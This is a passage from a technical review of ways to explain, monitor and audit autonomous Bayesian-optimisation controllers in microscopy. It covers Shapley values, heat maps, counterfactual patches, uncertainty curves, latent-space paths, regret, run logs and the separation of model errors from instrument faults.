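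For each candidate, CoExBO shows Shapley values for the score, the predicted value and the uncertainty. It also maps the model's predictions over the two settings with the largest Shapley values. In one example, the ordinary candidate had the higher score, but the explanation for the preference-based candidate gave most weight to the lithium salt, which fitted the chemists' understanding of conductivity. An expert may be right to choose the lower-scoring candidate because its explanation is more plausible, but an explanation can also seem plausible because of a shared mistake.

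This format would suit instrument tuning, where each trial takes minutes. It would work poorly for a fast spectroscopy run, because asking for a choice at every point would bring back the approval delay, but the system could still ask which of two regions to search next during a pause. People can also easily compare two image patches by eye, although the Shapley values and the two-setting maps have no obvious counterpart for images.

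*Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) introduces TNTRules, a method that turns the surrogate model into ranges of settings. The software samples the search space evenly, uses the Gaussian process to compute a prediction and an uncertainty at each sample, and groups similar samples. Each group becomes a rule stating that if every setting lies within certain limits, the result should lie within a certain interval. The software then ranks the rules and discards the least useful. In an example from training a neural network, the recommendations were to leave four settings alone, move away from a batch size of 64, and choose any number of training passes from 19 to 49.

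A colleague taking over a tuned microscope could learn from such a rule that the gain can vary within a range, while the drive amplitude should stay where it is. The rule would not explain why the optimiser chose a particular gain to try next, because such rules describe the whole landscape that the model has learned. On six neural-network tuning tasks, between 81 and 100 per cent of sampled predictions fell inside the rules' stated intervals, but these were the Gaussian process's own predictions, since obtaining real results would have taken too many resources. The intervals also widen as the model's uncertainty grows, so a rule can be correct but uninformative.

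*BONSAI* (Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) makes the recommendation itself simpler. The paper observes that ordinary optimisers change many settings at once and often push unimportant ones to their limits. Its method takes the best-scoring candidate and tries returning each changed setting to its default. It keeps the reset that lowers the score least, then repeats this with the remaining settings until any further reset would lower the score too much. The experiments with expected improvement allowed the candidate to lose up to 20 per cent of its advantage over the best score among points already measured.

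Suppose a proposal changes the focus and two other lens settings and scores 0.90, while the best score among the measured points is 0.50. The allowed loss is then 0.08. Resetting one lens setting lowers the score to 0.89, and resetting the other as well lowers it to 0.85, so BONSAI accepts both resets. Resetting the focus too would lower the score to 0.60, so BONSAI keeps the focus change. The operator now has one change to check instead of three, and knows that BONSAI kept it because most of the expected benefit would disappear without it. In the published tests, BONSAI took about one and a half times as long as ordinary optimisation to generate a candidate.

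Microscope tuning often has a trusted alignment that can serve as the default BONSAI needs. If the default is poor, the simplest recommendation will be poor too. The method works best when the operator can change each setting independently. If two lens settings compensate for each other, resetting either one alone may appear to worsen the result even though resetting both would be harmless, and a procedure that tries one reset at a time can miss the option of resetting both. The harness or control software should recheck the simplified combination against the instrument's limits, since it differs from the one the optimiser proposed.

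### Explaining a choice between image patches

None of these methods transfers directly to a controller that compares image patches. As Roccapriore and colleagues note, even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels has 64 inputs. An exact Shapley calculation would need about $1.8\times10^{19}$ groups of pixels. Sampling can reduce the work, but a pixel is still a poor unit of explanation because it has no physical meaning of its own, and replacing some pixels while keeping others creates images that no sample would produce. A rule giving a range of values for one pixel would be useless, and a patch of the sample has no default to return to. Shapley values would be meaningful for a few measured features, such as particle size or distance from an edge, but they would then explain a model that uses those features, which may differ from the DKL model running the experiment.

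A heat map instead colours each pixel by its influence on the result. *Deep Low-Shot Learning for Biological Image Classification and Visualization* (2020) describes the basic recipe: compute how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. For the upper confidence bound, this gradient splits just as the score does,

$$\nabla_x\alpha=\nabla_x\mu+\beta\,\nabla_x\sigma,$$

so the software can draw one map for the predicted value and one for the uncertainty. If the uncertainty map concentrates on a streak left by the scan, the "unfamiliar structure" may be an imaging artefact. Other methods build the weights into the model. *Gaussian Process Regression with Local Explanation* (2020) gives each prediction its own set of pixel weights, and on handwritten digits it produced similar weights for different examples of the same digit. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with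 Gaussian Processes*, derive attributions that come with their own uncertainty. That would be valuable after ten spectra, when a crisp heat map would suggest far more knowledge than the model has.

*CPathOGen* (2026), a study of models for tissue images, points out that a heat map is reliable only if it changes when the learned model changes. A laboratory can test this by shuffling the measured numbers among the patches, refitting the model and drawing the map again. If the new map highlights the same particle edges, it is picking out edges in the image regardless of what the model learned. An operator looking for edge plasmons would find such a map especially convincing. Even a reliable heat map shows only which parts of the image influence the model, not whether the model responds to an edge's brightness, its shape or its distance from another particle.

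Similar measured patches are more useful to the operator. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes methods that rewrite a neural network's prediction as a sum of similarities to its training examples. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) warns that one such method explains only the network's final layer and requires a particular form of training. A DKL prediction is already such a sum, so software can report the exact weight of each measured spectrum. The operator can then judge by eye whether the patches the network treats as similar really are similar.

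The display could show the chosen patch beside the three most similar measured patches, with their spectra, similarities and weights. Similarity and weight can differ widely. If the chosen patch has a similarity of 0.8 to a single measured patch and the noise variance is 0.1, that measurement gets a weight of 0.73. If there is a second measured patch with the same similarity to the chosen one and a similarity of 0.9 to the first, each gets a weight of only 0.40, because the two provide much the same information. Ranking examples by their influence on the model's error can give a confusing answer to "why this point?". *RelatIF* (2020) found that the most influential training examples were often outliers or mislabelled, and that the same ones kept appearing for different inputs. Such examples could still help someone looking for bad spectra.

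Candidate B's uncertainty is high, so even the most similar measured patches may look quite different from it, which would help explain the choice. If they look almost identical to B, or if a particle's nearest neighbours are specks of dust, the operator has reason to doubt how the model measures similarity. *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system for curiosity-driven Human-in-the-loop automated experiments* (2023) found that the choice of kernel matters for limiting such spurious connections. It also reports a live force-microscope run in which 10 initial samples and 100 further steps took under 30 minutes, or roughly 16 seconds per measurement. At that pace, an operator could glance at a few patches without stopping the run.

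A counterfactual patch shows what would have to change for the controller to rank a location lower. One way to make one is to generate an altered image, but the smallest change that affects a network is often meaningless to a person. Narayanaswamy, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020), in *Using Deep Image Priors to Generate Counterfactual Explanations*, found that a standard method often made invisible changes to irrelevant parts of the image. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) therefore requires a counterfactual to be realistic as well as similar to the original. *CPathOGen* also checks that the generated image contains the requested change. Generating counterfactuals might be worth the effort at a microscope to explain why a model is uncertain. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) generates them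 for images that a model handles poorly, including ones with altered brightness, contrast or noise. If a small change in brightness would make the model confident about a patch, its uncertainty probably comes from the imaging conditions rather than a new structure.

Using a real patch as the counterfactual ensures that it is realistic. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the nearest training example with a different label. This idea is easy to adapt to an optimiser, whose candidates have scores instead of labels. As Pratiush and colleagues note, every patch is available from the beginning of a DKL run, so the software can search them for the one that looks most like the chosen patch but has a much lower score. It should compare the images themselves, because two patches that are close together in latent space will usually have similar scores. It should also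 allow for small shifts, since moving an atomic lattice by one pixel can change almost every pixel value.

Another advantage of a real patch is that the operator can measure it. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 at the chosen point and 0.3 at a nearly identical patch. The operator could take a 100-millisecond spectrum at each to test whether the sample shows the same difference.

### When the surrogate model is wrong

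Such a test is necessary because every method here explains the surrogate model. The Shapley values, ranges, heat maps and similarity weights can all describe the model correctly even when the model is wrong about the sample. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the Gaussian process fits well enough. Adachi and colleagues noticed that the experts they worked with tended to expect an "oracle" that understood the whole scientific process, although the model had been fitted to very little data.

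Suppose that in the first ten spectra of the nanoparticle run, every strong edge signal happens to come from a bright particle. The network may learn to associate the signal with brightness, when the real cause is the shape of the edge. A heat map would highlight the bright edge, the most similar measured patches would also show bright edges with strong signals, and the split score would show a high predicted value with low uncertainty. All three explanations would match what the operator expected. Measuring a dim edge of the same shape, offered as the counterfactual patch, would reveal the mistake if its signal were just as strong.

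Uncertainty can mislead in the same way, because the model's estimate of it may be badly calibrated. A speck of dust may look unlike anything measured so far and so get a high exploration score. The explanation "The controller chose this point because the model is uncertain about it" is then true, but the measurement is wasted, and the operator needs to see the raw patch to recognise the dust. The display should also keep the prediction beside the result after each measurement. If the model predicted 0.80 for A with an uncertainty of 0.05 and the spectrum gives 0.40, the result is eight standard deviations from the prediction, and the operator should not rely on the explanation until the cause is clear.

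## Following a run and reviewing it afterwards

Each of a controller's last 15 measurements can be justified on its own even if most of them were wasted. For example, the surrogate model may have predicted a strong signal near the same cluster of particles at every step, and comparing each choice with the best alternative would have confirmed it. The operator has to look at the whole sequence of choices to notice the problem, during the run and then in more detail afterwards.

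### Replaying runs on a sample with known answers

*Explainability and human intervention in autonomous scanning probe microscopy* (Liu, Ziatdinov and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of how to follow a run and review it afterwards. It is the journal version of their comparison of three acquisition functions on a ferroelectric film of lead titanate. The polarisation lies in the plane of the film in some regions, called *a* domains, and points out of the plane, either up or down, in others, called *c* domains.

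The group had already recorded a hysteresis loop at every point of a grid on this film, so the new study needed no microscope. A DKL controller chose 200 positions one at a time, receiving the stored loop from each before choosing the next. The scalarizer was the area of the loop, which reflects the work needed to switch the polarisation. The group repeated the run with three acquisition functions: expected improvement, the upper confidence bound and maximum uncertainty.

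They used stored data to compare different paths across the same sample. A live run records the loop only where the controller measured, so nobody can tell what it missed elsewhere. Running a second controller on the same spot would not give a fair comparison, because the first has already switched the polarisation there and worn the tip. With a full grid of stored measurements, every path starts from the same untouched sample, and the software can check every prediction against a recorded value.

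However, a replay has no drift, tip wear or beam damage. The patterns described below come almost entirely from replays, so they show what a healthy or unhealthy run looks like when the instrument works perfectly.

### The learning curve

The learning curve plots the mean uncertainty over all the patches in the image after each refit, usually with a band for the spread. For $M$ patches after $t$ measurements,

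$$\bar\sigma_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_t(x_i),\qquad s_t=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(\sigma_t(x_i)-\bar\sigma_t\bigr)^2}.$$

The spread matters because the mean can hide a small group of unfamiliar structures. Suppose 1,700 of 1,764 patches have an uncertainty of 0.05 and the other 64 have 0.90. The mean is only 0.08, but the standard deviation is 0.16, about twice the mean.

On the lead titanate film, the mean fell faster with expected improvement and the upper confidence bound than with maximum uncertainty. The expected-improvement curve also had a clear bend, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that the controller had come across a new type of behaviour. The spread was small at first, grew in the middle of the run and shrank in the second half. The small spread at the start is not a sign of success, because with only a few spectra the model probably can't yet distinguish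 the structures it has learned from those it hasn't.

A smoothly falling uncertainty curve can be a sign that a run is stuck. In *Unraveling the Impact of Initial Choices and In-Loop Interventions on Learning Dynamics*, Slautin, Liu and colleagues (2024) replayed many runs on the same lead titanate data, each from five starting points, and examined the first 50 steps. In the runs they call normal, the mean uncertainty fell overall but fluctuated a lot, especially early on, and uncertainty peaked sharply in some patches when the controller encountered a rare structure. In the other runs, the curve fell smoothly and the spread hardly changed. Those controllers kept measuring around the same few places, which the paper calls exploratory stagnation. Their curves were smooth because new measurements of the same structure differed little from the model's predictions.

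Stagnation occurred in 10 to 25 per cent of runs with all three acquisition functions, and how the starting points were picked made no notable difference. It could last for more than 30 steps, ending only when the controller had measured every available position around the trap. Thirty wasted spectra are a tolerable 15 per cent of a 200-point run, but 60 per cent of a 50-point run on a beam-sensitive sample.

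The curve also can't show whether the controller is choosing well. In 15 further replays, Slautin and colleagues picked every position at random, and at first the uncertainty fell as fast as it did under the controller. Part of the drop in any such curve therefore comes from having more data, which almost any policy would have collected.

There is some evidence that the long-term trend in DKL uncertainty is meaningful. When the same group trained DKL on larger and larger sets of starting points, 50 times for each sampling method, the average uncertainty and the average prediction error both fell. This is consistent with Kalinin's finding that a one-step drop in uncertainty is a poor predictor of the change in error, because averages over many repeats can fall together even when single steps within one run are mostly noise. An operator should therefore give more weight to a drop in uncertainty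 between two pauses than to one between two spectra, and should still check it against spectra not used for fitting.

The uncertainty curve can fall even if the model has learned nothing about the remaining patches. This happens when the software averages only over patches that have no spectrum yet, because measuring a difficult patch removes it from the average. Kalinin avoids this by tracking uncertainty on the same 32 images throughout the run. He also divides it by a fixed scale taken from the starting measurements. He still warns against comparing the values between types of model, because each type computes uncertainty differently.

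A companion curve follows only the point the controller is about to measure, showing its predicted value, its uncertainty and, in a replay, its true value. On the lead titanate film, both this curve and the true values were very noisy, so the noise was not simply a modelling fault. Liu and colleagues judged progress by the lower edge of the scatter, which moved down during the run. On a live display, a single bad value on this curve should not cause alarm.

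### The path over the image

The simplest way to follow a run is to draw each measured position on the overview image, coloured from blue for the first to red for the last. This needs no extra model, and the operator can compare the positions with structures visible in the image.

With expected improvement and the upper confidence bound, many of the points on the lead titanate film lay on the boundaries between large a and c domains. Few lay in the fine stripes of alternating a and c domains, although the stripes covered most of the surface. From this, Liu and colleagues concluded that the property they were looking for was not strong in the stripes. They had used the path to form a physical hypothesis, that the boundaries matter for switching, without analysing the neural network.

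Reading a path this way requires knowing whether the controller was maximising or minimising the scalarizer. The article describes the general aim as maximising it, but attributes the downward trend in predicted values to the optimiser minimising it. If the controller was seeking small loop areas, a cluster of points on a boundary would suggest that loops there are small, not large. The points look the same in both cases, so the display should state next to the image whether the scalarizer was being maximised or minimised.

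When a run is going well, the path usually starts scattered and then concentrates on a recognisable kind of structure, ideally on several separate examples of it. A path that stays clustered in one part of the image regardless of what is there is a warning sign. According to Liu and colleagues, this often points to an instrumental effect such as tilt, which can make the signal vary from one side of the image to the other.

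Concentrated sampling can also be what the operator asked for. In one of Kalinin's simulated examples, a DKL controller rewarded for strong signals stayed mostly in the region where the signal was strongest, while one rewarded for reducing uncertainty also visited an isolated feature on the other side of the image. Neither path was faulty, but each would have been a poor result under the other controller's goal. Kalinin chose these runs for display before seeing how they ended. This precaution is useful for any laboratory that illustrates its reviews with examples, because it is easy to find one attractive path among many.

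The path normally shows where the controller told the instrument to go, but errors in the scanning system can put the beam or tip somewhere slightly different. The distance between points on the sample is also a poor guide to how varied the measured features are. For example, ten points spread across the whole image may all lie on the same kind of domain wall.

### The path in latent space

To track the variety of structures in a run, the software needs a map that places similar structures close together. Liu and colleagues made this map with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patch into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the patch from them. Their version handles rotation separately, so a domain wall gets nearly the same coordinates at any angle. All the patches exist before the first spectrum is measured, so the software can train this network once and plot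 the whole run on a fixed map. The DKL model's latent space is unsuitable because each refit changes the network and moves all the points.

The software draws the density of all the image patches behind the measured points. Common structures form a peak and rare ones lie towards the edge. In the normal runs of Slautin and colleagues, the controller took more measurements where there were more patches. In the stagnating runs, the measured points gathered at the edge of the map, and the centre, where the most common structures lie, stayed empty. The trapping points were the same in every run, so they apparently came from the sample rather than from where a run started.

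The 2023 study had found a similar empty centre. All three acquisition functions concentrated sampling on the part of the map that corresponds to walls between a and c domains, and left the central peak unsampled. That peak represented the dense stripe pattern, the most common structure on the film. Liu and colleagues' physical explanation was that more factors can affect the property near a wall than elsewhere, including the wall itself, strain and defects.

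This may well be right, but the later study makes the result harder to interpret, because an empty centre is one sign of stagnation and both studies used the same data. Other signs are evidence against stagnation. The points on the image lay along many boundaries instead of around a few spots, and the expected-improvement curve had a bend where a stagnating one would have been smooth. The 2023 article shows one path per acquisition function, which is too few to tell how much of the pattern came from physics and how much from trapping.

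The score in the maximum-uncertainty run ignores the predicted value, so the run must have avoided the stripes because the model's uncertainty there was low, not because the predicted signal was weak. The low uncertainty could have been justified, since a few random starting points on such a film would mostly land on stripes. It could also have been wrong, and the map cannot show which.

Chance is easier to rule out. Suppose 60 per cent of all patches lie in the central region, but none of the first 15 spectra come from there. Random sampling would produce this result with a probability of $0.4^{15}$, or about one in a million. The operator can be sure that the policy is avoiding the common structures, and can then measure a few of them to check whether it should avoid them.

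Distances on this map are easier to use than directions. Slautin and colleagues could only suggest that one axis of their map reflected the overall signal level and the other the contrast of domains and walls, and they warn that such axes can be very hard to relate to physical features. A display should therefore show a few actual patches from the visited and unvisited parts of the map. The map also leaves out the spectra, so two patches that are close together on it can have quite different loops, for instance because of a defect too small for the image to resolve.

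After the run, the software can train another autoencoder on only the measured patches. This autoencoder shows how the structures the controller selected differ, for instance in the position or contrast of a wall. Liu and colleagues call this feature discovery and recommend it for reviews and pauses, because its output is harder to interpret than a point on a map.

### How the indicators disagreed on a trapped run

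Pratiush, Roccapriore and colleagues (2025), in *Building workflows for an interactive human-in-the-loop automated experiment (hAE) in STEM-EELS*, tried all three indicators on stored electron energy-loss spectra from plasmonic nanoparticles. EELS is the usual abbreviation for this kind of spectroscopy. Their scalarizers were the intensities in three energy bands: one for a plasmon shared by the whole cluster, one for plasmons at particle edges and one for plasmons inside the particles. Each run took about 100 steps, and two of them illustrate success and failure:

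| | Followed the particles | Stuck in empty space |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition function | Expected improvement | Expected improvement |
| Exploration margin $\xi$ | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Patch size | 5 pixels (about 26 nm) | 10 pixels (about 51 nm) |
| Path length | 1,642 units | 2,495 units |

The second run kept measuring vacuum, where there is no particle to support a plasmon. Anyone looking at its path on the image could have seen that something was wrong. The two runs differ in both margin and patch size, so comparing them does not show which setting caused the trapping. Across all the simulations, runs with small patches were more likely to get trapped, the opposite of what the two examples suggest. This was particularly true of runs that combined 5-pixel patches with maximum uncertainty, the acquisition function that one would expect to explore most.

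Path length was meant to turn the picture into a number. It adds up the distances between successive measurements:

$$L=\sum_{i}\sqrt{(x_i-x_{i+1})^2+(y_i-y_{i+1})^2}.$$

The study's two versions interpret the longer path differently. The preprint, *Building Workflows for Interactive Human in the Loop Automated Experiment (hAE)* (Pratiush, Roccapriore and colleagues, 2024), takes it as a sign of broad exploration that might help to avoid traps. The journal version describes the same run as stuck and treats the shorter path as the good one, though it keeps the earlier remark about broad exploration.

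Both readings are possible because path length doesn't measure coverage. A run of 100 spectra that alternates between two spots 50 pixels apart has a path 4,950 pixels long but visits only two places. A run that moves through a 10-by-10 grid in 5-pixel steps has a path only 495 pixels long but samples all of a 50-by-50-pixel image. If the software divides the image into 25 squares and counts how many contain a measurement, the first run scores 2 and the second scores 25. This count is easier to interpret than path length, though a low value can be right for a controller that is supposed to concentrate on one feature.

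The uncertainty curves would have been even less help. Among the settings compared, a margin of 0.08 gave the highest average uncertainty and the highest uncertainty at the next point, which Pratiush and colleagues describe as undesirable, but it was also the margin used in the run that followed the particles. This fits the lead titanate results, where an exploring controller kept finding things its model could not yet predict. An alarm triggered by high uncertainty would probably have interrupted the better run and let the other keep measuring vacuum.

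In latent space, the runs with 5-pixel patches gathered around one spot, those with 10-pixel patches around two main spots, and those with 15-pixel patches around several. Small patches contain less structure, and the 5-pixel patches hardly differed along one axis of their map, so there was less variety to find. A single cluster therefore does not necessarily mean that a 5-pixel run was trapped. Operators should only compare latent-space paths from runs with the same patch size.

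No single indicator would have worked on both samples. Vacuum is obvious in an image of nanoparticles, but a stagnating run on the ferroelectric film could look like a sensible focus on one kind of structure until the operator checked the density map. *PATHFINDER* (2026) accordingly describes the nanoparticle work as monitoring real space and latent space jointly. Its own controller goes further by using latent space to look for new structures, while a separate part of the system models the measured response. This should reduce the need for an operator to notice that common or unusual structures are missing. An operator who finds a trapped run can, for example, change the acquisition function, use a different scalarizer or place a few measurements by hand.

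### Comparing the live model with later models

When the run is over, the reviewer can judge each decision with more data than the controller had at the time. Liu and colleagues distinguish three models for this purpose:

- The live model is the one in use at a given step, fitted only to the spectra recorded up to then.
- The final model is fitted to every spectrum the run collected, 200 in their case.
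- The complete model is fitted to the whole grid of recorded spectra. In an ordinary experiment it doesn't exist, because avoiding a full grid was the reason for using a controller.

They define regret as the difference between what the live model predicted for a patch $x$ at step $t$ and what the final model predicts for it:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_t(x)=\mu_t^{\mathrm{live}}(x)-\mu^{\mathrm{final}}(x).$$

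The mean over all patches gives one value per step. On the lead titanate data this curve was noisy, but the group could still use it to identify the stage of the run when the model learned most. A reviewer can go straight to that stage and look at the spectra that changed the predictions.

The name is misleading, because in optimisation regret normally means how far a result falls short of the best possible one. Kalinin uses the word in that sense. If $y_{\max}$ is the largest value anywhere in the data and $b_t$ is the largest measured so far, the regret is

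$$r_t=y_{\max}-b_t.$$

In his nanoparticle data, the largest value was 255, so a run whose best spectrum so far scored 230 would have a regret of 25. Regret is never negative, and it measures real success at finding a strong signal. But calculating it requires the true maximum, which is unknown during a live experiment.

The difference between two predictions is always available after a run, but it does not show how accurate either one is. Suppose the live model predicted 0.60 for a patch at step 40, the final model predicts 0.45, and the true value is 0.80. The live prediction is 0.20 too low and the final prediction is 0.35 too low, so the later one is worse. Yet the regret is 0.15, which could be misread as a sign that the live prediction was too high and the final model corrected it.

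Averaging can also hide disagreement. If the live model's predictions were 0.3 above the final model's on half the patches and 0.3 below on the other half, the mean regret is zero although the two models disagree everywhere. A display should therefore plot the mean absolute difference next to the mean regret. The regret curve also approaches zero at the end of every run, because the live model becomes the final model at the last step. This happens even in a trapped run, where both models have learned from the same narrow set of structures, so they can agree closely and both be wrong about everything else.

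The complete model, trained on the full data, is a better reference when it exists, but Kalinin warns that another model could reach a lower error. For a live run, the closest practical substitute is a set of test spectra kept out of the fitting.

A reviewer should also judge each choice by the data available when the controller made it. The point measured at step 40 may score low under the final model but still have been a sensible choice given the first 39 spectra. To check whether the controller followed its policy, the reviewer needs the live model's scores from that step, because the final model's scores show only whether the policy would make the same choice with more data.

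Whether a run succeeded depends on its purpose, so Kalinin scores each simulated run on both the strongest signal it found and its prediction error over 300 hidden measurements. With a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, runs that sought strong signals found stronger ones, while runs that sought uncertainty gave better predictions across the sample. DKL was especially good at finding the strongest signal when set to reduce uncertainty, but the random forest predicted the rest of the sample better within the limited time of a run. A reviewer who used only one of these scores could therefore rank either model first, depending on which score they chose.

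### Changing the scalarizer after the run

Because the instrument saves whole spectra, the reviewer can work out what the controller would have done with a different scalarizer. For step 61, for example, the software takes the first 60 spectra, reduces each one with the new scalarizer, refits the model and recomputes the scores. If the top-scoring point is unchanged, the choice of scalarizer didn't affect that step. Otherwise, the new top-scoring point is where the controller would have measured.

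Like the flip point for $\beta$, the answer holds for one step only, because in an ordinary run nobody records the spectrum that a different choice would have produced. Liu and colleagues state this limit in their preprint, but the sentence is missing from the journal version. The software can repeat the calculation at all 200 steps, but each of the 200 answers takes the original path up to that step as given. Joining the alternative points would produce a path that no controller would have followed. Only a stored grid makes it possible to simulate the alternative run from start to finish.

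In the published comparison, the group tested whether points chosen for one property are also useful for learning another, a related question that applies to a whole run. They took the positions that the controller had selected for loop area. At each step, they fitted one model to the height of the loops and another to the coercive field, which is the field strength needed to reverse the polarisation. Each model predicted a map of its property over the whole image, and the group compared this map with the true one using the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images are. They repeated this with randomly chosen positions for reference.

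The maps of loop height and loop area improved in much the same way, while the maps of coercive field developed slightly differently. Liu and colleagues say this is because loop area and loop height both depend on remanent polarisation, the polarisation left when the voltage returns to zero, while the coercive field has other causes. Geometry probably contributes too, because the area of a roughly rectangular loop is its height times its width, and the coercive field sets the width. If height varies more than width across the film, area will mostly follow height. The difference was small and came from one film, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of a general rule.

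The method could save instrument time. A researcher who collected 200 spectra to study one property may later want to study another, and a refit can show whether the existing points predict it well enough. Computing the structural similarity index requires the true map, so outside a replay the researcher would have to test the predictions on held-out spectra instead.

If switching scalarizers changes the next point, that is weak evidence that the two capture different physics. In the nanoparticle simulations, Pratiush and colleagues gradually shifted the limits of the energy band, and the proposed next points fell into several distinct clusters. They think this happened because many particle arrangements give nearly the same signal, so many candidates have almost equal scores and a slight change can give a distant one the highest score. Before drawing conclusions from a new scalarizer, a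 reviewer should change the old one by an amount that ought not to matter. If the next point moves just as far, the move seen with the new scalarizer is not evidence of different physics.

The analysis is also limited to rules that somebody thinks of trying. *Beyond Scalar Objectives* argues that some nanoscale phenomena are hard to express as a single number, even though an expert can recognise them. Its method has experts judge which of two measurements looks more promising and learns from those judgements what to look for. The equivalent in a review is to set aside time to look through the saved spectra by eye, starting with those whose values the model predicted worst.

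### What to save for the review

The log specified for the 200-point nanoparticle run records each command, the executed settings, the raw spectrum, the candidate scores and any change by the operator. This largely meets Kalinin's minimum for each decision: what the system knew, which action it chose, how the instrument carried it out and what it observed next. The reviews described above need more, because refitting a neural network later may not reproduce the model that made the decision. Storing a predicted value and an uncertainty for each of 1,764 patches at each of 200 steps takes about 3 megabytes. The model's weights usually take more space. Storing 100,000 weights at four bytes each adds 80 megabytes over 200 steps.

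The software should also save:

- the overview image, the patch size and the position of every patch, since a new patch size changes both the model and the latent-space map;
- the starting positions, how the software chose them, and the random seeds used for the choice and for training;
- the scalarizer's value for every spectrum and any warning from the peak fit, including spectra that the operator later rejected;
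- the code of the scalarizer, and whether the controller was trying to raise or lower its value;
- the acquisition function and its settings at each step, with a mark wherever a random rule picked the point;
- the live model's weights, predictions and uncertainties at each step;
- the position that the beam or tip actually reached for each measurement, so that the reviewer can check the path against later images;
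- the autoencoder that produced the latent-space map, because a newly trained one would arrange the patches differently;
- the test spectra kept out of the fitting, and the step at which anyone first used them to change the policy, since after that they are no longer an independent test;
- the operator's reason for each intervention, in a few words, and the command log if a language-model agent ran the instrument.

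## Telling model errors from faults in the instrument or sample

Suppose that at the 100-spectrum pause in the nanoparticle run, the last dozen spectra are all far from their predicted values. The cause could be the scalarizer, the surrogate model, the instrument, an unfamiliar part of the sample or a real discovery. The operator should find out which before acting, because reshaping an undamaged tip can take hours, and excluding a region that looks bad may exclude the most interesting part of the sample.

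### Five causes and how to separate them

| Cause | Sign on the display | Cheapest check | Documented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scalarizer rewards the wrong thing | High numbers for spectra that lack the feature of interest | Look at the top-scoring spectra with the fit drawn on them | At the X-ray beamline, fits reported an orientation where there was no valid peak |
| The surrogate model has false confidence | Results far outside the stated uncertainty, although the raw spectra look normal | Refit the model from several random starts and compare the predictions | In a simulation by Kalinin, a neural network's predictions could get worse as its uncertainty fell |
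| The instrument has a fault | Errors that start at a particular time, or measurements that crowd one side of the image | Measure a reference area again | The tip that the operator bent on purpose in the tests by Cheng and colleagues |
| The region is unfamiliar | High uncertainty and large errors for one kind of structure | Measure a few more examples and see whether the errors shrink | In-plane domains on a ferroelectric film, described below |
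| The discovery is real | Clean, repeatable spectra that the scalarizer or model does not fit, always at the same kind of structure | Measure that structure at several separate places | A bend in a learning curve that Liu and colleagues took for new behaviour, though nobody confirmed it |

It makes sense to check the raw spectra and the refits first, because this uses no beam time and cannot harm the sample. Reference measurements and a fresh image come next, and further spectra from the suspicious structure come last. If the image shows streaks or sudden jumps, the operator should check the instrument first.

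A scalarizer can be wrong even when its code works. Some controllers look for spectra that their model predicts badly, on the assumption that measuring these will improve the model most. Chowdhury, Narasimha and colleagues (2026) tested such a controller in *Quality-Controlled Active Learning via Gaussian Processes for Robust Structure-Property Learning*. They used 1,225 stored pairs of image patches and hysteresis loops, and added artificial noise to about 30 per cent of the loops, all in one part of the image. The controller kept choosing points in the noisy part, because no model can predict noise. By the last round, its model had a mean squared error of 0.0394 on clean loops, higher than the 0.0355 for a model trained on randomly chosen points. An operator who looked at the raw loops would have seen the problem early.

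The in-plane domains show how easily one cause can be mistaken for another. When Pratiush and colleagues ran standard DKL live on a lead titanate film, it spent most of its measurements on these domains, and only 17 per cent of its loops were open enough to be informative. Restricting the search to domain walls raised the figure to 57 per cent. The scalarizer worked correctly, giving the closed loops values near zero. The group's explanation is that the image contains too little information about the loop in those domains, so the model stays uncertain however many spectra it gets. A few extra measurements would therefore distinguish such a region from one that is merely unfamiliar, where the errors should shrink.

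### Where the errors fall

For each new spectrum, the software can take the prediction it saved before the measurement and compute a standardised error:

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-\mu_{t-1}(x_t)}{\sqrt{\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)+s^2}}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the measured number, $\mu_{t-1}$ and $\sigma_{t-1}$ come from the model before it was given that number, and $s^2$ is the noise variance. The display should plot these errors against time, on the overview image, and on the latent-space map. If the tip changes shape at step 80, the errors shift from step 80 onwards, whatever structure is under the tip. Tilt tends to produce a gradual change from one side of the image to the other. If the model predicts one kind of structure badly, the errors cluster in one part of the latent-space map, even if those patches are scattered over the sample.

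The effects of time and structure can be hard to separate, because the controller moves from one kind of structure to another during a run. If it reached the smallest particles at step 80, errors that start then could come from the particles or from the instrument. Remeasuring an area that was measured before step 80 should show which.

Drift is harder to recognise. When Kalinin shifted image patches in stored data away from the positions of their spectra, all four types of model he tested made worse predictions, although the spectra had not changed. Some structures were more sensitive than others. A shift of a few pixels hardly alters a patch in a uniform area, but at the edge of a particle it may replace the edge with vacuum. Drift could therefore cause errors mainly at edges, where a researcher studying edge plasmons would most like to find something new. The researcher can check for drift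 by taking a fresh image and aligning it with the original. In Kalinin's simulation, however, faster scans were more blurred and could make this alignment less reliable.

### Checking the stated uncertainty during a run

A model is calibrated if its errors are as large as its stated uncertainties imply. Each error can be standardised by dividing the difference between the measurement and the prediction by the combined uncertainty from the model and the measurement noise. If the errors areGaussian, about 68 per cent of the standardised errors should lie between −1 and 1, and about 95 per cent between −2 and 2. Leaving out the measurement noise would cause false alarms. If the model's uncertainty is 0.05 and the measurement noise is 0.10, only about 35 per cent of results will fall within 0.05 of the prediction, even if the model is calibrated. Some software already includes the noise in the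 uncertainty it reports, so the laboratory needs to check whether its own does.

Suppose that 22 of 50 new measurements, or 44 per cent, fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. A calibrated model would average 34, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{50\times0.68\times0.32}\approx3.3,$$

so 22 is about 3.6 standard deviations too low. If the measurements were independent, a calibrated model would do this badly only about once in 3,000 tries. For Gaussian errors centred on zero, 44 per cent means that the real errors are about 1.7 times as large as the model states. With only 50 points, the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5.

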